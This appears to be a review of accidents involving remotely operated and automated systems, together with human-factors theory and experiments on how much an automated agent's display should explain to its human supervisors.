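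The crew had never practised this situation. Their simulator could reproduce about 71 emergencies, while the aircraft had 760 possible failures and alerts. The simulator also could not combine a failed touchdown with the aircraft leaving the runway and a video picture. The cabin held five people, and the pilots were used to three. One of the extra people, a spare pilot sitting behind them, said "engine cut" just before the first pilot cut the engine, and the pilots could not tell who had spoken.

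Thales made the Watchkeeper and helped to fund the analysis, and three of the paper's five authors worked for Thales or were affiliated with it, though the paper criticises the display. The Ministry of Defence (2019) withheld some of the contractor's technical details when it released the inquiry's report. In connection with two Watchkeeper crashes in 2017, Janes quotes Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, as criticising Thales and the ministry for imposing a "disproportionate level of complexity" on crews.

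### Steering from the wrong console

Operators on board can be confused in the same way. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The helmsman had been handling both the steering and the throttles, so the captain ordered the throttles moved to the next console to reduce his workload. The crew unknowingly moved the steering as well. The helmsman then found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering, although the steering still worked from the other console. When the crew tried to slow the ship, the touchscreen throttles were not linked, so they at first slowed only one of its two propellers, which turned the ship further towards the tanker.

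The NTSB also investigated and found that the ship was in a backup steering mode that let one console take control without the other's agreement. It mostly blamed the Navy for poor training and inadequate bridge procedures. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, reports that the Navy first blamed the crew, and that the Navy's own review later criticised designers who add automation "without considering the effect to operators" trained on older equipment.

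In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones. A sailor can see and feel whether two levers are side by side, so this should make mismatched throttles much easier to notice. Physical throttles help less when steering moves to another console. For that problem, the NTSB recommended that these destroyers use the backup mode only in an emergency.

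### Where the missing information was

In each case, some evidence could have corrected the operators' picture, but they would have had to find it in different places.

| Accident | What the operators did not know | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The track was a friendly aircraft | Absent: no transponder reply, little contact with other units |
| F-18 | Readying a launcher would fire it | In the batteries' mode setting, which the order did not mention |
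| Tempe | A pedestrian was crossing | In plain view through the windscreen, unattended |
| Tempe | The software could not classify her | Absent from the tablet |
| Watchkeeper | The drone was climbing | On the flight display, in a weak alert and in readings nobody was watching |
| John S. McCain | The steering was at another console | On the bridge, but hard to find in a hurry |

A better screen could not have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado much, because the information they lacked never reached their control station. They needed a working transponder, a link to other units, or software that showed how doubtful its label was. The Watchkeeper's operators had the right facts on a screen, but a more vivid picture beside them suggested something else. That video had been added for reconnaissance, where it was useful, but it made the station more misleading during landing. At Tempe,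 a display of the software's uncertainty might have helped an attentive operator, but this one was looking at her phone. Only something that didn't depend on her watching a screen, such as an early audible warning or automatic braking, could have made up for that.

### Negligent operators or an unsuitable task

The evidence of operator negligence is strongest in the Tempe crash. The operator's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She had completed three weeks of training, and the company banned phones. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed she had not. The NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the car because she was distracted by her phone.

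The opposing argument is that Uber gave her a job that people do badly. The NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor at" monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse at it as failures become rarer. She had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the car driving itself. Other operators used their phones too. Uber caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and the real number was probably higher because its checks were infrequent and usually followed a report. The NTSB therefore listed Uber's weak oversight and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

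These arguments are compatible. Uber should have expected inattention and planned for it because the task was difficult, but that difficulty does not show that this operator was unable to leave her phone in her bag. The second argument is more useful for preventing another crash, because replacing an operator leaves the next one with the same job. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second hold, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

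Inattention of this kind cannot explain the other accidents, because the Patriot crews, the Watchkeeper crew and the destroyer's bridge team were all attending to the problem. They could be called negligent only for misjudging the evidence, and hindsight bias makes that hard to assess, because once the outcome is known, the right clue seems more obvious than it was at the time. After the F-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias and says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Lynch and colleagues admit that hindsight may affect their own model of what the Watchkeeper crew should have done.

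Investigators can reduce the bias but not remove it. At Tempe, police drove the car slowly towards an officer standing where the pedestrian had been. The driver reported seeing the officer from 637 feet away, but was expecting to see someone. The NTSB was more careful when it estimated what an attentive operator could have done. Because drivers on a curve do not usually look outside their lane, it assumed the pedestrian entered a normal driver's field of view only when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact.

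It is also hard to say how often such errors occur, because nobody counted the occasions when the same conditions did no harm. For the Patriot, the rate can be calculated per flight or per engagement. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. Hawley counts 11 engagements in the campaign, so nearly a fifth of them were against friendly aircraft. The rate per engagement is a better guide to how far a crew should have trusted a decision to fire.

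Forces News reports that crashes had wrecked five of the fleet of 54 Watchkeepers, but this figure does not show how many landings went well or how often crews had correctly judged a landing from the video. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Recordings from an inward-facing camera could have shown how often operators looked away for long periods on trips that ended safely, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation.

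## What theory predicts about displays, controls and attention

Someone designing a new control station needs to know which faults to expect before they cause an accident. Several theories from psychology and engineering predict such faults, but they come mostly from work on text editors, industrial plants and airliners. Their predictions may not hold for drones and driverless cars.

### Two gaps between operator and machine

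*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gulfs between an operator and a system. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system is doing and the operator's judgement of whether it is doing what they want. The gulf of execution lies between what the operator wants and the actions that the controls offer. Wider gulfs take more mental work to cross.

They illustrate the first gap with a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the meter shows only its level, so the operator has to read it, wait, read it again and work out the difference. A dial showing the rate of change would remove the arithmetic. The drone pilot who wrote down pitch and roll figures to keep track of them faced the same gap. The Ikhana pilot, who needed seven steps to answer a routine request from air traffic control, faced the second gap.

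The theory predicts that operators will judge a situation faster and more accurately if the display shows the quantity they are trying to control. For a drone climbing to a set height, that means showing its rate of climb and the height at which it will level off, as well as its current height. This approach can fail if the designer misjudges the operator's goal. Hutchins and colleagues point out that a piano is more direct than a violin for playing middle C, but less direct for producing vibrato. They also warn that a specialised interface makes the expected tasks easy but may make others impossible. An operator may need to do one of those other tasks in an emergency.

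Practice makes the prediction harder to test. An expert user of the text editor vi said they only had to think "delete that word" and their fingers typed the command. Hutchins and colleagues argue that practice makes a gap easier to cross without narrowing it, and that users then credit the interface with their own work. If so, veterans' satisfaction is weak evidence that a control station is well designed. A trial that used only veterans on routine missions could miss a gap that would reappear on an unfamiliar task.

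### Drawing the machine's limits

Around 1990 the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design, which starts from what the physical system can and cannot do. The designer analyses the system at several levels, from its purpose, through the physical laws it obeys, to its components. The display shows how these levels are related, so the operator can see when a limit is near or a normal relationship no longer holds. The method is meant mainly for unforeseen faults, for which the operator has no procedure.

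In an invented example, a survey drone has 20 minutes of battery left, and the operator wants to keep 5 in reserve. The drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air, so a headwind of 5 metres per second on the way home will reduce its ground speed to 10 metres per second. At that speed it can cover 9 km in the remaining 15 minutes. If the headwind rises to 10 metres per second, the distance falls to 4.5 km.

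A conventional display would show battery charge, wind and distance from home as three numbers, none of them alarming. An ecological display would shade the part of the map from which the drone could still get home, and this area would shrink as the battery drained or the wind rose. If the wind picked up while the drone was 6 km out, the operator would see the edge of the shaded area pass over the drone.

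*Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems* (Kilgore and Voshell, 2014) applies ecological interface design to teams of different unmanned vehicles. The aim is for operators to see and reason about what the automation produces, and to direct it. Ecological displays can show the automation's plans as well as physics. In one display that Chen and colleagues reproduce, dotted lines show the automated system's planned actions.

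If Vicente and Rasmussen are right, operators with such a display should notice a breach sooner than operators reading separate numbers. The advantage should be largest for unfamiliar faults and may be small on routine flights. If the battery gauge is wrong, or ice adds drag that the software does not account for, the shaded area will be wrong but still look convincing. The method also helps less where the important limits are not physical. A designer could easily have drawn the car's stopping distance for the Uber operator in Tempe, because it follows from speed and grip, but no comparable rule determines where a pedestrian will walk next.

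### Slips that come with skill

The gaps explain why an operator may not know what to do, while Norman's 1981 theory explains how an operator who does know can still do something else. He examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. In his account, an intention activates a set of learned routines, and each routine starts when conditions seem to match. He gives the example of driving to the fish shop by a route that is almost the same as the way home. If the routine for the unusual turn is not active enough at the right moment, the driver goes home instead.

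An action can go wrong at three points in this process. The control-station examples and remedies below are applications of the theory.

| Where it goes wrong | Types of slip | At a control station | Remedy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | Misjudging the mode; intending something too vague to pick out one action | Pulling the fuel lever instead of the flap lever | Show the mode; make controls feel different |
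| Activating the routine | A more familiar routine takes over; steps drop out | Following last week's route although today's differs | Mark the point where today's task departs from the usual one |
| Triggering the routine | Acting too early or not at all | Sending a prepared command before the drone is clear of a hill | Block the command until the drone is clear |

The second row implies that experience can make some errors more likely. Operators with hundreds of hours on an old station should slip more often than newcomers at the steps where a new station looks the same but works differently. The Nogales pilot, who had flown mostly on an older drone, fits this pattern, but he was also in a hurry and not fully trained. Norman thought that most slips have several causes, so after an accident an analyst can often place the same slip in more than one class. Researchers could test the prediction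 fairly by naming the risky steps in advance and counting the errors veterans and newcomers make at them. The prediction would be wrong if the veterans did no worse.

### Automation that changes mode by itself

The text editors that Norman studied changed mode only when the user did something. An autopilot can also change mode because the aircraft has reached a set height or is about to exceed a safe limit. An Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after its autopilot entered a descent mode that left the engines idling. Selecting a lower height could trigger that mode if the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected height. The crew discovered what had happened about ten seconds before impact.

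Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define an automation surprise as an event in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. They find that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the crew does not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions were present in the Watchkeeper accident. The drone abandoned its landing by itself, the crew had never practised that situation, and the alert was easy to miss.

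Woods and Sarter also report that airline crews generally discover a surprise from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays about the automation, for example when the aircraft flies through the height at which it should have levelled off. A remote operator relies on displays to learn about the aircraft's behaviour too, without the sounds and sensations of a cockpit. Surprises therefore probably last longer at a remote control station, though Woods and Sarter studied airline crews.

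Automation can also hide trouble by correcting for it. An autopilot may keep an iced-up aircraft steady until it has almost no control left to apply, and the pilot then takes over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to fly. A human co-pilot would have mentioned the growing effort. Woods and Sarter want displays to similarly show when the automation is having difficulty or nearing the end of its range. They also want displays to emphasise mode changes and what will happen next, in a form operators can take in at a glance. On a drone's control station, a countdown to the lost-link climb would do this better than a label that changes once the climb has begun.

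Designers can easily overdo feedback. Woods and Sarter reject a sound that plays whenever the automation is active, and they warn that adding an alarm for each new problem produces more data without better feedback. Their theory does not predict how much feedback is right. It also does not predict which of the three conditions matters most, since they tend to occur together in real incidents. An experimenter could separate them by giving two groups the same automation and training, but alerting only one group when the automation changes mode on its own. If both groups noticed the changes equally late, better feedback would not solve the problem.

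### The hard part, with less practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate.

One task left to the operator is to take over when the automation fails. Bainbridge describes experienced plant operators who could move a process to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, whereas beginners made it swing above and below the target. The experts' fine sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching becomes something like a beginner. When that person takes over, something is usually wrong with the process, so the job calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge adds that the first generation of automated plants relied on operators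 who had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would not have those skills.

An operator who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A remote assistant who receives a question from a stationary robotaxi gets no such time. If she is right, people who have just joined a scene should make worse decisions than people who have been following the same vehicle, even when both see the same images.

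The operator's other remaining task is to watch for failures. Citing laboratory studies from 1950, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is there because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator also cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

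Some experimental evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation by Manzey's team in which an automated aid diagnosed faults, occasionally incorrectly. The aid improved performance overall, but about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had used the most automated version also did worse when they had to return to manual work.

How far the argument applies depends on what the operator must do after a failure. Bainbridge accepts that a machine should shut itself down when doing so is simple and inexpensive. A delivery robot that can stop safely on a pavement doesn't need an expert driver on call, but a drone can't simply stop in the air. She considers a reliable automatic response necessary for failures that unfold within seconds. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues that nobody should build the system.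 Uber did nearly the opposite in Tempe when it suspended the car's braking for one second so that the operator could take over.

Bainbridge recommends that operators regularly take manual control or, if that is not possible, practice on a simulator. She concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in training. Written procedures cannot replace this training because they never cover every case, and she finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that most training, procedures and automation work only because people vary how they work, although designers usually treat that variation as a liability.

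### Trust as a response to evidence

An operator who cannot check everything has to decide when to rely on the machine. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They identify three kinds of evidence for it: what the automation has done so far, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. In Iraq, the Patriot's record against missiles was a reason to trust its automatic mode, but its purpose called for caution because its designers had not built it for skies full of friendly aircraft.

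An operator's trust in a robot can be too coarse if it does not vary with the situation. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 crossings a day, 15 of them over kerbs, and fails at three kerbs and nowhere else. It is 97 per cent reliable overall but only 80 per cent reliable at kerbs. An operator who trusts it equally everywhere may be right on average but will trust it too much at kerbs and too little elsewhere.

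Personal experience corrects this slowly when failures are rare. If a robot succeeds 99 times in 100 and its failures are independent, an operator has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 50 runs. For a robot that succeeds 999 times in 1,000, the chance is about 95 per cent. Fifty runs without a failure are therefore weak evidence of which robot the operator has, even though one fails ten times as often as the other.

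A display could supply the missing evidence by showing how reliable the robot has been in similar situations. The theory predicts that operators would then rely on the robot more where it is good and less where it is poor, so a test has to measure that difference rather than average reliance. The display might still change little, because an operator with six other robots waiting may accept a decision they don't trust. People also differ in ways that are hard to predict. In one experiment that Lee and See review, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53 per cent of its failures under one condition, while the other participants caught 19 per cent.

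### When a check pays

A simple model connects trust to the design of the display. Let *r* be the probability that the robot's decision is right, *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* the loss from a missed error and *c* the cost of checking. An operator gains by checking when

(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the expected loss that a check prevents. To use invented numbers, suppose the robot is right 99 per cent of the time, a check finds 80 per cent of errors, and a missed error takes 1,000 seconds to recover from. A check then prevents 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8 seconds of recovery work on average. If the check takes 10 seconds because the operator has to open a second screen and compare values, it takes more time than it saves. A better display that cuts the check to 4 seconds would make it worthwhile.

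| Reliability (*r*) | Average saving per check | Worth 10 seconds? | Worth 4 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 16 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| 0.99 | 8 seconds | No | Yes |
| 0.999 | 0.8 seconds | No | No |

More errors can get through when a robot becomes more reliable, because the operator may reasonably stop checking its decisions. With the 10-second check and a reliability of 98 per cent, the operator checks everything. The robot makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the operator misses four. At 99 per cent the robot makes only ten errors, but checking would take more time than it saves, so all ten get through. The operator loses less time in total, 10,000 seconds instead of 14,000, but someone crossing the road in front of the robot is at greater risk. With the 4-second display, the operator would go back to checking and miss only two errors.

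Real checks can take far longer than 10 seconds. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) had five experienced drone operators compare 13 health readings per aircraft with a paper checklist, using a screen that showed one aircraft at a time. Each check took about five minutes per drone. In the invented example, a check that slow would be worthwhile only if the robot were wrong more than 37 per cent of the time. Porat and colleagues also found that, with more automation, an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones.

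The model assumes that the operator knows *r*, although experience is a poor guide to it. It measures every loss in seconds, which makes little sense when somebody could die; a large enough *L* would justify checking even a very reliable robot. *c* should include whatever happens to the other robots during a check, which affects fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. The model also ignores the fact that an operator might overrule a correct decision or be misled by the same glare that affected the camera. Checking also keeps the operator's knowledge of the situation current for a takeover, a benefit the formula omits.

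### Where the theories conflict

More information can help an operator understand the robot, but it also takes attention. In the invented example, suppose a designer adds an explanation of each decision to the display that takes 4 seconds to check. Operators who read the explanation find 95 per cent of errors instead of 80, but each check now takes 10 seconds and saves only 9.5 on average. A busy operator may then stop checking altogether. The three-level model of transparency adds reasons and predictions to a display of the robot's current actions, so designers who follow it have to allow for the extra reading time.

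Removing information can also be risky. Bainbridge repeats a warning that an interface ideal for normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones. The second console at Nogales, which lacked engine data, is an example. An ecological display reduces this risk by combining several readings into one shape, but only for the relationships its designer thought to include.

Hutchins and colleagues want to minimise the mental effort of using an interface. Bainbridge wonders whether operators will learn much about a process if the display is so clear that they never have to think about it, because people remember best what they have worked to understand. Both could be right, since Hutchins and colleagues are concerned with the next few seconds and Bainbridge with an unfamiliar fault months later. An afternoon-long trial would favour the easy display whether or not Bainbridge's worry is justified.

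The conflict over reliability is harder to resolve. Lee and See want trust to match what the automation can do, so an operator who trusts a robot that is right 999 times in 1,000 is well calibrated. But that operator has very little reason to keep watching the robot, so good calibration does not produce the vigilance needed to catch the one error. Bainbridge rejects making the robot fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She would have automatic alarms monitor the robot, with "if necessary even alarms on alarms" to detect when an alarm stops working, though she warns that too many flashing red lights confuse people.

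## Experiments on showing what the robot is doing and why

To test how much a screen should explain, researchers give people the same robots and missions, vary the amount of explanation, and count the good and bad decisions. In most of these experiments, planning software recommends an action, the participant accepts or rejects it, and the researchers have made some of the recommendations wrong on purpose.

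### Goals, reasons and predictions

Much of this work starts from a model of what to show the operator in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014). The model applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to what an operator knows about the machine, which they call the agent. At level 1, the screen shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds what the agent predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain the prediction is.

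In 2016, Kimberly Stowers and her colleagues tested a screen for an operator directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent offers the operator two plans. In one mission, the vehicles have to find a man, and Plan A uses an aircraft called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives the screen's wording.

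| Level | What the screen adds |
|---|---|
| 1: goals and actions | The two plans, with no reasons |
| 2: reasoning | How heavily the agent weighs time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and remarks such as "Hawk is the fastest UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle) |
| 3: prediction | How well each plan should do on those four measures, and a forecast that "Hawk will arrive the quickest" |
| 3: uncertainty | "It is uncertain how long the search will take", and the agent's assumption that it will be short |

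Endsley's levels build on each other, since people cannot understand what they have not perceived, but a designer can combine the levels of a display more freely. The Army report suggests that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning in between. Bhaskara pointed out three years later that this was still untested.

Like Lee and See, Chen and colleagues want trust to match what the system can do. Their model therefore predicts that operators with a more transparent interface will accept more correct recommendations and reject more incorrect ones.

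### Measuring awareness and workload

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a researcher freezes the simulation without warning and asks the operator what the robot is doing, why, and what will happen next. A major advantage is that the answers can be marked right or wrong, but the pauses interrupt the task, and the questions may hint at what to watch for next time. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) avoided the pauses by sending the questions as messages from a commander during the mission, six for each level of awareness, although answering them is extra work for the operator.

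The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is simpler, as people score their own grasp of the situation. These scores are better evidence of confidence than of awareness, because someone who has missed something important usually doesn't know it. The Watchkeeper crew who cut the engine of a climbing drone were sure that it was on the grass, and they might well have rated their own awareness highly a second earlier.

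A 2022 review by Koen van de Merwe and two colleagues, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found that researchers had measured situation awareness in only nine of 17 studies. In those nine, more transparency either improved situation awareness or made no difference to it.

Researchers usually measure workload with the Task Load Index, a NASA questionnaire. People rate six sources of load: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of sources, they pick the one that mattered more. The number of times they pick a source is its weight. If someone rates mental demand at 80 out of 100 and picks it in five of the 15 pairs, it contributes 5 × 80 ÷ 15, or about 27 points, to a total out of 100.

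Participants fill in the questionnaire after a block of missions, when they may remember the hard moments best. Some researchers instead ask for a single rating from 1 to 10 after every mission. Wright and colleagues also tracked eye movements and pupil size, which do not depend on memory or honesty but are hard to interpret. A long look at one spot can mean deep thought or daydreaming, and pupils respond to light as well as to effort.

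### When the extra information helped and when it hurt

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the Army's first large test of the model. Participants chose between two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. The agent always recommended Plan A, which was sometimes the wrong choice. The basic screen showed only the plans. A second screen added the agent's reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped chart. A third also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

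Showing reasons raised people's acceptance of correct recommendations from about 76 to 87 per cent, and adding uncertainty notes raised it by only two more points. The notes made much more difference for wrong recommendations, which people rejected about 55 per cent of the time with the basic screen, 67 per cent with reasons, and 81 per cent with reasons and uncertainty. People took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload. This result matches the model's prediction.

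Wright and colleagues found a different pattern. Their 60 participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while also watching camera feeds for threats. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 detours over three missions, and six were wrong. Participants could catch a wrong suggestion by remembering what the commander had told them, such as that a hazard on the original route had cleared. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog. A third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one or six hours.

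| Share of wrong recommendations accepted | Plan only | With reasons | With reasons and one more item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | 45% | 33% | 19% (what the agent is unsure about) |
| Wright and colleagues | 54% | 19% | 44% (how old the report is) |

Giving reasons helped participants in both experiments. "Dense fog" probably gave Wright's participants something definite to compare with the commander's messages. Adding the age of the report removed most of the benefit. The age was accurate and took only a few words, so the amount of text is unlikely to be the explanation. Wright and colleagues attribute the effect to ambiguity. A six-hour-old report of fog might or might not be out of date, and nothing on the screen helped participants decide. Mercado's uncertainty notes specified what was in doubt, which may be why they prompted people to look more carefully.

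People's opinions of RoboLeader were a poor indicator of how well they used it. Bhaskara reports that the group that saw only the reason caught the most errors but rated the system as the least usable. That group also trusted it least, though trust differed little between the groups.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about the alternative route as well as the original one. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how many wrong suggestions people accepted, and differences between individuals mattered more. An explanation from the robot may not help much if operators can already see the hazards. Telling participants the age of the report still appeared to make their decisions hastier and worse.

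Other Army studies found a point at which more information stopped helping. Selkowitz's team paused the task to question people monitoring a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. According to Bhaskara, their understanding and predictions were best when the screen showed the robot's reasons and expected outcomes, and also showing uncertainty did not improve them further. In an earlier route-planning study by Wright, people used more fuel when the screen showed the predicted effects of each route than when it showed only reasons.

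In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), Stowers's team reports that showing uncertainty seemed to make the screen less usable but improved performance. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, add that showing uncertainty did not raise trust any further, and that more transparency need not mean more work. A designer who chose a display based only on operators' preferences could therefore leave out information that improves performance.

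### How a score can rise while errors get through

Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice are separate skills, and researchers often combine them in one score. They borrow it from signal detection theory, which deals with telling a signal from noise. The score is called sensitivity, or *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often cannot tell them apart and scores 0.

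Suppose that operators with an old display accept 85 per cent of right advice and 45 per cent of wrong advice. Their sensitivity is 1.04 − (−0.13), or about 1.16. With a new display they accept 95 per cent of right advice and still 45 per cent of wrong advice, so their sensitivity rises to 1.64 − (−0.13), or about 1.77. This large increase comes entirely from accepting more right advice, and they catch no more errors than before.

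The rise in sensitivity is meaningful. If the operators had only become more agreeable, with their sensitivity still at 1.16, accepting 95 per cent of the right advice would have meant accepting about 69 per cent of the wrong advice too. With the new display, they accepted a smaller share of the wrong advice than that. Whether this improved safety depends on the consequences of each kind of error, since rejecting a good route wastes a few minutes but accepting a bad one may put a vehicle in front of a train. Anyone reading these studies for safety should look for the share of wrong advice that people rejected, and be wary if a paper gives only the combined score.

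In Mercado's experiment, people got better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The average percentages imply that sensitivity rose from about 0.8 to 2.1, mostly because people rejected more wrong advice. This has been much harder to achieve in Australia.

### The Western Australian experiments

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments in which students do the same task. A student sees a map with a search area and two unmanned vehicles, and chooses the better vehicle for the mission. Each vehicle has a score for travel time, for how easily others could discover it, and for fuel use, and lower scores are better. The weights of the three scores vary by mission, for example 80, 10 and 10 per cent, or 45, 45 and 10. Rain or other conditions along a vehicle's path change its scores. Software uses the scores and weights to recommend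 one vehicle.

The basic screen shows little more than how much each score counts. The fuller screen also shows which vehicle the software rates better on each score, with bar charts of how it calculated the ratings. A symbol above a bar marks each condition included in the calculation, next to the amount that condition added or subtracted. If the software left out the rain, the rain symbol is missing.

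*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested 131 students on 200 missions each, half with each screen. The advice was right 75 per cent of the time, and students had 25 seconds to decide. The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in results that the display explains after setting aside other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

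| Measure | Basic screen | Fuller screen | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | No reliable effect |
| Sensitivity | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 0.09 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 58 | 61 | 0.05 |

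Almost everything improved, but the students were no better at rejecting wrong advice. In each block of 100 missions, 25 recommendations were wrong, and the students accepted about seven of them with either screen. They also became more inclined to agree with the software (effect size 0.18).

In 20 practice missions without advice, the students chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the software. With advice, based on the figures above, they were correct about 82 per cent of the time with the basic screen and 86 or 87 per cent with the fuller one. The advice by itself therefore seems to have saved time without making the students more accurate, though the comparison is rough because they had had more practice by the time they received advice.

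This result may differ from Mercado's partly because of what the screens showed. Mercado's agent sometimes gave wrong recommendations, but the supporting information it displayed was always accurate, so a careful reader could use it to see that the plan was poor. In the Australian task, the explanation itself was wrong. The software drew a neat chart from a faulty calculation and might outline the wrong vehicle's bar in green. To catch the error, a student had to notice a missing symbol or check a number against the map. A faulty robot is more likely to produce the Australian kind of explanation, since a car that has misread an object will use the misreading to explain its plan.

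### Telling the operator how sure the software is

The 2024 experiment also tested confidence labels. For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labelled to show whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence, respectively, and the labels were accurate. Accurate labels should be a simple way to direct students' attention, because they could check the lower-confidence recommendations more carefully.

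Overall, the labels made no difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students did respond to them. When the software was highly confident, they accepted 91 per cent of right advice instead of 87 and decided 1.7 seconds faster, but they rejected only 64 per cent of wrong advice instead of 74. Both changes in accuracy had an effect size of 0.23, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The 64 per cent figure rests on only ten pieces of wrong advice per student.

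The researchers found no sign that the labels and the fuller screen worked together. They had hoped that low confidence would prompt students to study the charts, but students who saw "somewhat confident" became slower and more sceptical without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

Confidence labels have worked elsewhere. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the system's changing confidence followed its wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice there was right just 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and some did. In the Australian task, low-confidence advice was still right more often than not, so rejecting it all would have been a mistake, and the label could only show students which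 advice to check. A confidence display is probably most useful when it changes what the operator should do, rather than how worried they should be.

### Information without a recommendation

One remedy for people deferring to a recommendation is to leave it out and show them only the analysis. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students, who each completed 120 missions. Half the missions came with a recommendation, which was right 82.5 per cent of the time. One group saw no analysis, another saw bars showing each vehicle's final score, and a third also saw how the software had calculated those scores.

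Recommendations raised accuracy from 85 to 89 per cent (effect size 0.16) and saved more than a second per decision. Students who had the analysis also had to say after each mission whether it was accurate. They were right 94 per cent of the time without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one (effect size 0.05). This fits the idea that a recommendation makes people read less closely, but the difference is small and did not lead to better choices. Without a recommendation, students were no more accurate with the analysis than without it.

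When given a recommendation, students who also had the analysis chose correctly 91 per cent of the time, half a standard deviation better than those without the analysis. This is not firm evidence that analysis helps only when it comes with a recommendation, because its benefit did not differ reliably with and without one.

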